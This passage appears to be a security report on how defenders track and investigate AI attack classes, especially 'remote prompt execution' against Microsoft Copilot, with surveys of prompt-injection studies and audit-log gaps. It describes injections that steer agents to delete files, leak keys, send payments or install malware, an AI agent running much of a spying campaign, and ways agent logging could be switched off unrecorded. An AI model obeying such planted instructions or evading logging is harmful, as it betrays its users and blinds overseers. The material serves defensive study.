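ATT&CK changes more slowly than ATLAS. MITRE's *Version History* shows one major release each spring and autumn. MITRE also requires stronger evidence for ATT&CK entries. SCYTHE, a security company, says that MITRE adds only techniques it has observed in real operations. With no known criminal use of ChatMate, MITRE has little reason to add RPE to ATT&CK yet. Even if criminals started using RPE tomorrow, the entry might not appear until spring.

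MITRE has been adding AI to ATT&CK, mostly as a tool attackers use. The April 2026 release, v19, includes techniques for generating content with AI and for querying public AI services. It also has a new tactic called Stealth. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* explains that Stealth covers attackers who blend into normal operations while security tools keep running but fail to detect them. The October release, v20, adds more AI techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

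ATT&CK's main advantage for a SOC is that it helps with detection. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for enterprise networks in v20. An analytic is a specific way to look for a technique in an organisation's records. EC-Council lists only tactics, techniques, case studies and mitigations as components of ATLAS, so a team that finds a relevant ATLAS technique will probably have to write its own detection rule. Even with ATT&CK, having many rules can make a team overconfident. The MITRE research programme led by Sundar studied 144 rules for Windows security logs and concluded that a rule's link to an ATT&CK technique does not show how deep or how good the detection is.

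Anthropic has tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use AI. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques, matched them to ATT&CK v18 and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports 13,873 observed actions, all of which fitted existing ATT&CK categories.

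The categories did not capture how the attackers combined these actions. A state-sponsored group received the maximum score of 100 after setting up Claude Code to carry out most of a spying campaign by itself. The group used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques did not set the group apart. Anthropic argues that the difference was an AI agent linking the stages and deciding what to do next, which had no identifier in ATT&CK.

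Anthropic designed the score, which partly measures how much the model contributed to the harm, so a group that handed most of its work to the model was likely to score high. The 832 accounts also include only Claude users whom Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail. But neither problem affects the finding that ATT&CK v18 had no entry for an AI agent running an attack. Anthropic says it is discussing changes with MITRE. MITRE's summary of v20 mentions new AI techniques but not this kind of orchestration.

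RPE poses a similar difficulty, although the AI involved belongs to the victim. An analyst could match each step of ChatMate to a known technique and still have nowhere to record that someone was reading Copilot's answers and choosing the next question.

### PR3TACK, OWASP and NIST

PR3TACK is an open framework that tries to catalogue attacks before criminals use them. Vishal Thakur of the software company Atlassian built it, and it is still at version 0.1. According to Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them*, each entry belongs to one of three priority tiers. High-priority entries have working proof-of-concept code, medium-priority entries have a technical argument that still needs validation, and low-priority entries are ideas from academic research or from investigations in progress.

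The entries fall into seventeen categories, several of them original to the project. One covers attacks on security analysts' judgement, for example by getting them used to false alerts. Coding agents may already be getting analysts used to false alerts by accident, if Sophos's data on the agents' everyday behaviour are typical.

PR3TACK fills an obvious gap in ATT&CK but a smaller one in ATLAS. A technique with working code, which would go in PR3TACK's top tier, would often already count as feasible or demonstrated in ATLAS. For AI attacks, PR3TACK could add the medium and low tiers, but a SOC can do little with those because it has no example of the attack to write a detection rule from. They are more useful to people who design AI products and can still change the design. PR3TACK's value also depends heavily on whether enough people contribute.

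OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks risks instead of recording attacks. Damianakis and Psounis note that its list for language-model applications has put prompt injection first in every edition since 2023. OWASP also published a guide to threats against AI agents in February 2025 and added two threats to it that December. Developers can use the list and the guide as checklists, but a security team would have learned little from either about ChatMate, which began with prompt injection, already the top-ranked risk.

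NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft taxonomy on 9 November 2026. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks against agents, which it calls "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents the taxonomy as a common language for later standards and practice guides. Anyone who thinks those standards should cover remote prompt execution (RPE) can comment until 18 December.

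### Reports of real use

Evidence that criminals are using an attack usually comes last, and for some attacks it may never come. Some evidence already exists for prompt injection in general. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. These figures count planted instructions, not successful attacks, but they show that people outside research teams are attempting prompt injection.

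Companies can report incidents to MITRE's AI incident-sharing database. A report can help establish that attackers are using a technique, and its details can help other companies look for it. But somebody has to notice the incident first, which John and his employer might never have done. A lack of RPE cases in an incident database is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using the technique.

Many industries also have sharing groups, in which competitors, such as rival banks, exchange warnings in confidence. Members may hear of an attack there before the victim will discuss it publicly. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI threats, under the Department of Homeland Security. A company would need to confirm that the centre is running and open to it before relying on its warnings.

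Governments also publish advice, such as the guidance on agentic AI that the United States and its allies released in spring 2026. That guidance placed the risks within existing cybersecurity frameworks and is a poor source of news about attacks. It may matter more to a company's lawyers. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that such guidance will influence what the law requires of companies that use agents.

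### A watch list

The list below is for a company that uses AI assistants and has its own SOC. A smaller company could give the whole list to one named person and drop most of the quarterly reading. A vendor should add the inbox where researchers report flaws, which its product security team should read daily.

| How often | What to read | Who owns it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Advisories from the vendors of the AI products in use and of the cloud services underneath them; posts by researchers who study those products | The SOC analyst responsible for threat intelligence | Attacks that affect a product in use, even if the advisory names only a component |
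| Monthly | Changes in ATLAS; warnings from the sector's sharing group; newly announced conference talks | A detection engineer | New case studies, and techniques that have moved from demonstrated to realized |
| Quarterly | ATT&CK after its spring and autumn releases; changes to OWASP, NIST and government guidance; PR3TACK | The security architect | New detection methods, and risks to consider before buying or building the next AI product |

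## How can a team judge whether a newly named attack class needs action?

Anyone who keeps such a watch list will soon have more names than they can investigate. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack on Microsoft Copilot called Reprompt and, in the same article, listed ZombieAgent, Lies-in-the-Loop, GeminiJack, CellShock and GATEBLEED. ZombieAgent is a variant of an earlier attack, ShadowLeak. Lies-in-the-Loop is also called HITL Dialog Forging. GATEBLEED is a hardware flaw, unrelated to prompts, that can reveal what data an AI system was trained on.

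The names also describe different parts of an attack. "Parameter-to-prompt injection" refers to how the attacker gets in, through a prompt hidden in a web link. "Agentjacking" refers to what happens to the victim's agent, and "remote prompt execution" (RPE) to what the attacker can do afterwards. "Promptware" covers the whole attack. Reprompt arguably fits three of these four names.

Researchers have good reasons to coin names, since a name makes a finding easier to search for and discuss. It also helps to win conference slots and press coverage, and customers if the finder sells security products. None of this makes a finding wrong, but it does mean that the word "new" in a headline is poor evidence that a company should change anything. Five questions are more useful:

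1. Is the mechanism new, or is it a known one in a new place?
2. What must be true for the attack to work?
3. Do we have those conditions?
4. Has anyone used it outside research?
5. Would we notice if someone used it on us?

If a newly named attack uses an old mechanism, the team's existing defences and tests may already cover it, but the attack can still be urgent. Agentjacking, for example, is indirect prompt injection through an error report, which is a known technique. A company whose developers have connected coding agents to Sentry should still deal with it before studying an original attack on a product the company doesn't own.

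### Is remote prompt execution new?

Rubrik Zero Labs argues that the live exchange between attacker and assistant justifies a separate class because it had no equivalent before ChatMate.

The same post gives considerable credit to Reprompt, an attack that the data-security company Varonis published six months earlier. A victim of Reprompt clicked a genuine Microsoft link that carried a prompt. The prompt made Copilot fetch further instructions from the attacker's server, which could base each request on the previous answers. For example, if the answers showed that the victim worked in a certain industry, the server could ask for more sensitive details. The attacker kept control even after the victim closed the chat. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

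Rubrik calls Reprompt's control loop "closely related" and accepts that adaptive remote control had appeared before, but it sees two differences. Reprompt used internet functions that Copilot was meant to have, while ChatMate had to break out of a sandbox to create its channel. Varonis also did not publicly demonstrate a person typing any prompts they liked and reading the full replies.

Both differences are real, but neither is part of Rubrik's definition, which doesn't specify how the channel is created or whether a person or a program writes the next prompt. By that definition, Reprompt appears to be RPE, and ChatMate was not the first case.

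Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, had already given remote control a place in a larger scheme. The authors, who include Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi, argue that attacks which start with an injected prompt have come to behave like malware, and they call such attacks promptware. A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. This one has seven:

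1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text gets into the model's input.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer forbids.
3. **Reconnaissance:** the injected prompt has the model find out which data and tools it can reach.
4. **Persistence:** the instructions survive beyond a single exchange, for example in the assistant's memory.
5. **Command and control:** the attacker sends the assistant new instructions.
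6. **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, applications or people.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attacker steals data, moves money or does other harm.

Attackers can skip stages or merge them. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found only two, Reprompt and ZombAI, that achieved command and control through prompts alone. Johann Rehberger demonstrated ZombAI in October 2024 by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching new orders from GitHub, a site where developers share code.

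| | ZombAI (October 2024) | Reprompt (January 2026) | ChatMate (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | ChatGPT reads a web page | The victim clicks a link | The victim uploads a document |
| How new instructions arrive | ChatGPT fetches them from GitHub | Copilot fetches them from the attacker's server | A program in Copilot's sandbox passes them on |
| Who or what decides the next one | The attacker, by updating the GitHub page | The server, which can use earlier answers | A person who has read the full answer |
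| How long control can last | Across conversations, through the memory | Through the session, even with the chat closed | Until Copilot reaches its turn limit |

Remote control of an assistant by prompt is therefore at least 21 months older than Rubrik's post. Rubrik does have some answer to the kill chain, though, because command and control, as Brodt and colleagues define it, requires only that the attacker can send new orders, even without reading each reply first.

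ChatMate also fits the scheme awkwardly. Brodt and colleagues write that command and control is possible only if the AI application fetches the attacker's instructions from the internet, but Copilot itself fetched nothing in ChatMate. They describe other attacks in which an injected prompt runs code that installs ordinary malware, so control no longer passes through the model. ChatMate ran code too, but used that code to get back to the model. Their paper covers cases only up to January 2026 and does not discuss the term RPE.

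On balance, RPE is best understood as a more interactive form of a known stage. ChatMate used a new route to reach an existing capability.

### What the name adds and what it hides

The name is still useful because an investigator can tell from it that the hidden text may not contain the real instructions. After a simple injection, an analyst can read the hidden text and see what the attacker asked for. Varonis points out that this doesn't work for Reprompt, whose real instructions came later from the server, and the same is true of ChatMate. A team that might close a "prompt injection" ticket once somebody has deleted the file should keep an "RPE" ticket open until somebody has checked everything the assistant opened in that session.

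It also draws attention to command and control, a stage that defenders have neglected. Most published defences try to keep hostile text out or stop the model from following it. Brodt and colleagues count only three kinds of defence that help against command and control.

However, the resemblance to "remote code execution" can lead teams to treat RPE as a bug that a patch can fix. A team might see that Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-32193 and mark RPE as closed, although the fix removed only one route to it. The name also omits how the attacker got in, the stage at which a customer can do most to prevent the attack. An analyst who searches only for "RPE" will also miss ZombAI and Reprompt.

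"Promptware" has almost the opposite fault. It sounds like something that antivirus software should catch, but attackers like these attacks because the victim's computer may contain no malicious program. A team can avoid both problems by recording the mechanism in a plain sentence, such as "an outsider keeps sending instructions to an employee's assistant and reads the answers", and keeping the coined names as search terms.

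### Has anyone used prompt injection for real?

An attack may be called "used" when someone has planted an instruction, sold a tool for planting instructions, got a planted instruction in front of a real victim's agent, or stolen something. There is plenty of public evidence of planting but very little of theft.

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt injections from live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that some were fairly harmless, such as one that told AI systems to credit a particular man with the page's content and recommend him for consulting work. Others would have made an agent that obeyed them delete files, reveal a secret key or pay $5,000 through PayPal. The PayPal injection gave the exact amount, link and steps, which Forcepoint's researcher took as a sign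 that its author wanted it to work immediately and was not just probing. That seems a fair reading, but the article mentions no payment or victim. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text that pushes agents towards cryptocurrency payments.

Ten examples cannot show how common such injections are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the fullest count, with 15,387 confirmed injections. The count combines the paper's own scan of 1.2 billion web addresses, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, with results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. Only 13 of the injections were designed to steal data.

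The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. More than 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems away from personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,000 were meant to expose visitors as bots. An injection could count in more than one group. Almost four in five injections were part of the site operator's own content. Most prompt injection on the public web therefore seems to come from disputes between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages.

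The injections also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Google found much the same in monthly archives of two to three billion pages. Its researchers saw few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google gives no absolute numbers for the 32% rise in malicious injections over three months, so the rise may have started from a very small base.

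According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint suspected organised tools because it found the same wording on several sites. But the larger study by Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including many meant to protect a site's content, so shared wording may only show that people copy each other.

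These studies are reassuring about the public web, but much less so about a company's inbox. Both large searches began with phrases known from earlier injections, so they would miss an attacker who used different words. They also covered only public pages, while EchoLeak used an email and ChatMate used a document. A criminal who wants one company's data has no reason to publish the instruction where a web crawler could find it.

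Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page selling fake "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The criminal motive is hard to doubt. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using prompt injection, but it knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled a working ad reviewer.

Criminals are also selling tools for sending injections by email. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes adverts on closed forums for tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, from about $150 a month. An invitation can land in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant might read it without the victim doing anything. The tools may not be very good yet. One sample PDF contained an instruction for the reader's AI to send all spreadsheets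 to the attacker, but Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would process text in that part of the file. Proofpoint had not seen such attacks regularly or on a large scale, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Underhill's November 2026 summary, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds no evidence of wider use.

Talk on criminal forums is a poor measure of attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports research by the security company Bitsight on 16 underground forums. Between February and August, mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, rose by 67%. Mentions of ransomware on the same forums fell by 49%, which Bitsight attributes partly to takedowns and to criminals moving to closed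 channels.

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including agent add-ons such as skills and MCP servers, which offer tools to an agent. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. These are shares of the components that Ox already considered suspicious, and the article does not say how many there were, so the figures don't show how common these attacks are among all skills or MCP servers.

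A study by another security company, ESET, allows a rough estimate of the true share. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills, considered more than 25,000 suspicious (about 2.8%) and blocked more than 3,000 as malicious (about 0.3%). If Ox flagged skills at similar rates, its 26% would come to between 0.1% and 0.7% of all skills. The two companies probably apply different standards, so this range is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even the low figure matters to a company that lets employees install any skills they like. ESET's count of malicious skills had also risen from about 600 to more than 3,000 within half a year.

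The closest example to an attack on a real user comes from Forever Security. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company says it found a file in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes, with instructions for AI agents to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to accounts without a password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it on both Codex and Claude Code. It could not establish how the file got there. This is one company's account of one machine, but it describes working instructions in a place where a real agent could have read them.

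At least one attack has obtained money. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Brodt and colleagues include this among their 36 cases. Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try, so the case proves that persuasion can work but is weak evidence about crime.

None of these sources reports a criminal using RPE. Most could not have detected it, because they looked for planted text, forum posts or bad components, and RPE happens inside a private session. A team therefore has to read the answers to the fourth and fifth questions together.

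### A decision for one company

The answers should lead to one of three decisions:

- **Act now** if the conditions exist and the team knows of an open route, or if criminals are already using the attack against similar companies.
- **Test** if the team doesn't know whether the conditions exist or whether it would notice, and can find out at reasonable cost.
- **Watch** if a necessary condition is missing and somebody is responsible for checking that it stays missing.

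Suppose an insurance broker with 600 employees discusses remote prompt execution (RPE) on Monday 7 December 2026. All its staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, but neither of its two security analysts has ever opened the Copilot audit log. The company runs nothing on Azure Kubernetes Service, so Microsoft's June update doesn't affect it.

The analysts decide that the mechanism is mostly familiar. The broker's rules on suspicious attachments still apply, and it doesn't need to buy an "RPE product". It does need to change its response plan, which relies on the hidden text in a file to show what the attacker took.

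They then separate what ChatMate needed from what any RPE attack needs. ChatMate relied on flaws that Microsoft had fixed by mid-April, but RPE in general requires only the lethal trifecta, with an outside route that carries new prompts in as well as answers out. Brodt and colleagues similarly argue that an application open to injection is less dangerous if the attacker can't get any further along the chain.

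The broker clearly has the data, since its staff can open clients' medical and financial records. It also can't rule out the injection, because clients send it forms all day. The route out is less certain. The analysts know of no open one in Copilot, but they don't know which web functions and outside connections each department has switched on. A route need not involve a sandbox flaw, since Reprompt worked through an intended internet function.

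The analysts have no report of an RPE victim, but they know that criminals can buy tools for hiding instructions in emails and PDFs, which the broker's staff give to Copilot. At present they almost certainly wouldn't notice an attack, because nobody looks at the records.

The broker decides to test, because a few days' work can settle its two biggest unknowns. Switching Copilot off for 600 people would be a disruptive response to an attack with no known victims and no known open route. Simply watching would mean waiting for news of victims who probably wouldn't know they had been attacked.

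One analyst has until 15 January 2027 to list every function that lets Copilot exchange data with the outside. The other analyst will give a test account a harmless document that contains hidden instructions for Copilot to open an unrelated file, then check whether a colleague can spot that file in the records. If the list includes an outside connection that nobody needs, the broker will switch it off that day.

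The analysts set the next review for 8 March 2027. They will bring it forward if anyone reports a real victim, if a researcher publishes an open route into Copilot, or if a department asks for an agent that can browse the web and read client files.

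## Which records does an investigation need, and are they complete?

The insurance broker's test depends on Copilot recording the name of a file it opened. A real investigation needs much more, because an analyst has to find out what the attacker asked for, what Copilot sent back, and whether the attacker made any lasting changes.

The table lists the records that would let an analyst reconstruct a misused session. Its last column compares them with the common fields Microsoft documents for Copilot's audit log.

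| Record | Question it answers | Copilot's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the user and of any agent | Whose permissions applied, and which agent used them? | The user, the app, and the agent's name and version |
| Text of prompts and responses | What did somebody ask, and what did they learn? | An ID for each message, without the text |
| Retrieved sources | Which data did the assistant expose, and which item could have carried hidden instructions? | Each file, email or other item, with its sensitivity label |
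| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the model try to do, and what text came back to it? | The names of the plugins it used |
| Code runs | Did the assistant run a program, and what did the program do? | No common field |
| Outbound connections | Where could data have gone, and where could new orders have come from? | A marker if Copilot searched the web through Bing |
| Changes to memory and settings | Will the attacker's instructions survive, and did anyone weaken a control? | Administrators' changes to settings and plugins |
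| A common session identifier | Which of these records belong together? | IDs for messages and, in Teams, for the chat or meeting |

An investigation of remote prompt execution (RPE) needs the results of tool calls as much as the prompts, because ChatMate's instructions all reached Copilot as program output. It also needs a session identifier, because RPE is a conversation. Without one, the analyst has to match records by user and time, which is slow and can produce wrong matches if the same person has Copilot open in Word and Teams at once.

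### What Microsoft keeps for Copilot

A company that already has auditing on gets Copilot's audit log without extra setup or charge. An entry usually covers one prompt and its response. For each item Copilot accessed, the entry can show whether Copilot read, created or modified it, whether the action succeeded, and whether a policy blocked it. If the broker labels its files by sensitivity, its analysts could pick out the medical records first.

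The field-by-field reference for Microsoft's Copilot logs lists an ID for each message and flags that show whether the user wrote it and whether it looked like a jailbreak attempt, but not the message's text. A Microsoft training page can give the wrong impression, because it describes the logs as including "prompts submitted to Copilot".

Microsoft keeps the text elsewhere. TechInformed reports that Microsoft directs investigators looking for prompts, responses and the contents of Copilot's memory to Purview eDiscovery, a tool for legal searches, or to DSPM for AI, a related tool for overseeing how AI uses company data. Soto's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, for the data-analysis company Splunk, describes obtaining full prompts through eDiscovery, but searching for and exporting them took special privileges and several steps. Office 365 IT Pros'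 *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes another copy in compliance records in the user's mailbox. Those records held the list of files Copilot consulted and an encoded version of the exchange.

In June, Microsoft (2026) released a playbook for turning these scattered records into an account of what happened. Investigators using it work through scope, context and signal, in that order. In John's case, the scope would be one employee using Copilot late on a Friday. The context would be the form he uploaded and the acquisition notes that Copilot opened. The analyst would then weigh signals such as Copilot's injection flag. This order suits RPE because an attack may not trigger an alert to prompt an investigation.

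Investigators following the playbook would not see the attacker's questions, because the telemetry is what Microsoft calls "metadata-first", built around who, when and which resource. The full workflow also requires more than the basic log. TechInformed lists four Microsoft products that a team must license, including Sentinel, which collects and searches security records. The team also needs a senior administrator's rights to set it all up.

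Audit records can also expire before anyone checks them. By default, Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days. When Rubrik published ChatMate on 30 July 2026, a customer with that setting could still look back to 31 January, which covers the weeks before Microsoft's fixes. By mid-October, the last entries from before the second fix had expired. The broker's analysts will first open the log in December, so they won't be able to check whether anyone used ChatMate on them in the spring.

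### Shared formats for AI records

Most companies buy AI from several suppliers, which use different names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises how software reports its activity. Software that supports it produces traces. A trace follows one request through a system and consists of spans, each of which records a single operation, such as a call to a model.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines common names for the fields in such records, including the provider, the model, the conversation ID and an operation for running a tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes further conventions for MCP and the steps an agent takes, including a way to continue a trace from an agent into its tools. If every product followed these conventions, an analyst could trace a session from the first prompt to the last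 tool call, even across products from different vendors.

The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to Wang. On 4 December, Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", so the names can change. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, and v1.37 renamed the field for the AI provider. A developer can quickly fix a renamed field, but a saved security search that relies on the old name would return nothing, and an analyst could mistake the empty result for an absence of suspicious activity.

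Someone also has to build support into each product. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework, and describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this engineering. Suppliers are adding support themselves. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had begun a public beta that lets developers send traces from Claude-based agents to their own monitoring tools. Companies can also route all model calls through a gateway and record them there. Wang, whose company sells a gateway, points out that it misses whatever an agent does locally, such as running a tool on the same machine.

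Even a product that follows the conventions may keep too little for an investigation. The trace leaves out prompts, responses and tool arguments unless someone turns on their recording. The model's input field holds the chat history, including the results of tool calls, so a system with the default settings would have left ChatMate's orders out of the trace.

Sampling can also remove records that an investigation needs. Developers often keep only a fraction of their traces because that is enough to measure speed and errors. A company that keeps one trace in ten at random loses the records of nine sessions in ten, including those that contain attacks, so security records need a separate setting.

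### Why not store everything?

Microsoft deliberately left the text out of the audit log. People type confidential and personal information into Copilot, and Soto argues that a general log of their prompts would expose this information to any administrator with access. An attacker who took over one such administrator's account could read the whole company's secrets in one place. Traces raise similar concerns because, as Holloran notes, the company that stores a team's traces probably has looser access controls than the team's own database.

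The cost of keeping records depends heavily on what a company stores. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and each adds the same amount of text to the conversation. The model receives the whole history again at every step, so if each span stores that input in full, the trace holds 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 units of text instead of 40. Storing each message once and referring to it by its identifier avoids most of this repetition. An assistant that answers a few short questions a day is much cheaper to record. For a firm like the broker, privacy is probably a stronger objection than cost.

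TechRadar's *The next evolution of observability starts with telemetry*, an opinion piece by a sales executive at the monitoring company Dynatrace, recommends filtering records before storage to limit costs. This makes sense for performance data but is riskier for security, because the record of an RPE session looks like ordinary work until someone has a reason to doubt it.

Even metadata can be a burden in a lawsuit. Office 365 IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for an employee, the other side could demand those files, however briefly Copilot used them.

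No standard settles how much to keep. NHIMG, an industry journal, describes several compromises:

- **Redaction:** software removes names, account numbers and similar details before it stores the text.
- **Hashes:** the company stores a short fingerprint of each message. Anyone who later produces a copy can prove that it matches, but nobody can recover the message from the fingerprint.
- **Short retention:** the company keeps the full text for a limited time, which NHIMG suggests for internal agents that chain tools together and make riskier decisions.

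For RPE, hashes alone would be nearly useless, because the investigator doesn't have the attacker's prompts to compare with them. Redacted text is much better, since a request for every document about a merger is still recognisable after software has removed the names. Full text is best, but only while it is kept. Almost six months passed between Lahav's report of ChatMate and a public account of it, so text kept for 30 days would have been deleted long before the account appeared.

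Companies could reasonably keep metadata for at least a year and full text for perhaps 90 days, in a separate store that few people can open, with a way to stop deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. Wang advises companies to write the policy before turning on text capture. It should cover which systems may record text, what to filter out, where the text may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

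### Two faults in Microsoft's logs

All of this assumes that the log records what its documentation says it does. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, from the security-training company Pistachio, reports that in July 2025 Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer without the audit log naming it. This could happen by chance, and a user could also cause it deliberately.

Microsoft rated the fault "important", fixed it by mid-August and chose not to notify customers. A researcher at Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, according to Pistachio. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros tested one request of the kind that had triggered the fault, and the log named the files. Companies that still have log entries from before the fix can trust the files listed there, but Copilot may have accessed other files that the entries omit.

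The second fault concerned Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple and thorough way to look for missing records. The researchers created a new agent and carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation lists as logged. After 30 minutes they found entries for only two kinds of activity. They waited a full 24 hours in case the log was slow, searched again and compared the results with what they had done. Four kinds of action had left no entry:

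- changing how people must sign in to the agent;
- changing the agent's own logging, including its record of conversations;
- sharing the agent with other users;
- publishing a new version.

Together, these gaps meant that someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off its conversation logging without leaving a record of either change. The company would also have had no record of the conversations that followed, because Copilot's audit log covers only signed-in users. Microsoft's playbook includes a search for agents that don't require sign-in, and these gaps are a good reason to run it even when nothing seems wrong.

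Microsoft reproduced the fault and fixed it, and Datadog confirmed in October 2025 that all four kinds of entry were appearing. In November, two kinds failed again. These record changes to sign-in and to the agent's logging, and are probably the ones an investigator would need most. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing the entries only occasionally or not at all.

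Datadog sells detection rules that use these entries, but it published its method and a dated timeline, and Microsoft had confirmed the original fault. The two companies could both be right in their later disagreement, because an intermittent fault could easily have been absent on the day Microsoft's engineers tested, or in the customer account they used.

### What a successful test proves

Datadog's test passed in October, but the same procedure was failing by mid-November, so a team that tested only in October would have kept trusting the log.

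A few successful tests are weak evidence that a log is complete. If the log misses a fraction p of events at random, the chance that 30 test actions all appear is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So if all 30 appear, the miss rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. After one success in one trial, as in the check by Office 365 IT Pros, it could be as high as 95%. A team would need 299 successes in a row to bring this upper limit below 1%.

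Small tests are much better at finding large faults than small faults. If the log misses half of all events, five trials will reveal a gap about 97% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that misses are random, which may not have been true in either of Microsoft's cases. The Copilot fault depended partly on how the user phrased a request. An attacker who knows what makes a log fail can trigger the failure every time, so even a true average miss rate of 1% would not mean that the logs would catch that attacker. Varying the tests therefore matters at least as much as running more of them.

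The broker therefore needs a bigger test than the single planted file. One analyst could ask Copilot to use 30 harmless files, varying the wording and spreading the requests across Word, Outlook, Teams and the web chat, then wait 24 hours and count the log entries. This would take an afternoon, plus a short search the next day. Repeating a few of the requests every month would give the broker a chance of noticing if the log broke again.

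### Agents that nobody approved

If an employee installs an AI agent on a work laptop and uses a personal account, the company's Copilot log won't record it. Microsoft can record some use of outside AI apps, but only if the company turns on pay-as-you-go billing. Those records could also easily miss a home-made script that calls a model directly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

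In a November 2026 study, Canale and Soulis examine whether a company can find such agents on Windows computers. An agent usually holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does an installer or an administrator's script. They use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that behaves just like an agent but connects to a service with no AI. To tell the two apart, their open-source program, Agent Detector, tries to identify the service each program connects to. It has a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services, and also checks settings, installed software and traces of earlier use.

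They tested it on one laptop with twelve synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. Each test ran for about half a minute, and they repeated the whole set five times. The table counts a program as found or flagged if that happened in at least three of the five runs with an ordinary user's rights.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
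|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Searching by name missed the test agents because they were all home-made, but it found the commercial tools installed on the same laptop. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation.

Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis stress. They had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed some of the same tests. It caught two of the agents in only three runs out of five, and when run with administrator rights it found eleven of the twelve. Because the tests included so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can find runs from 74% to 100%, and that range applies only to this set of tests, not to the agents in a typical company.

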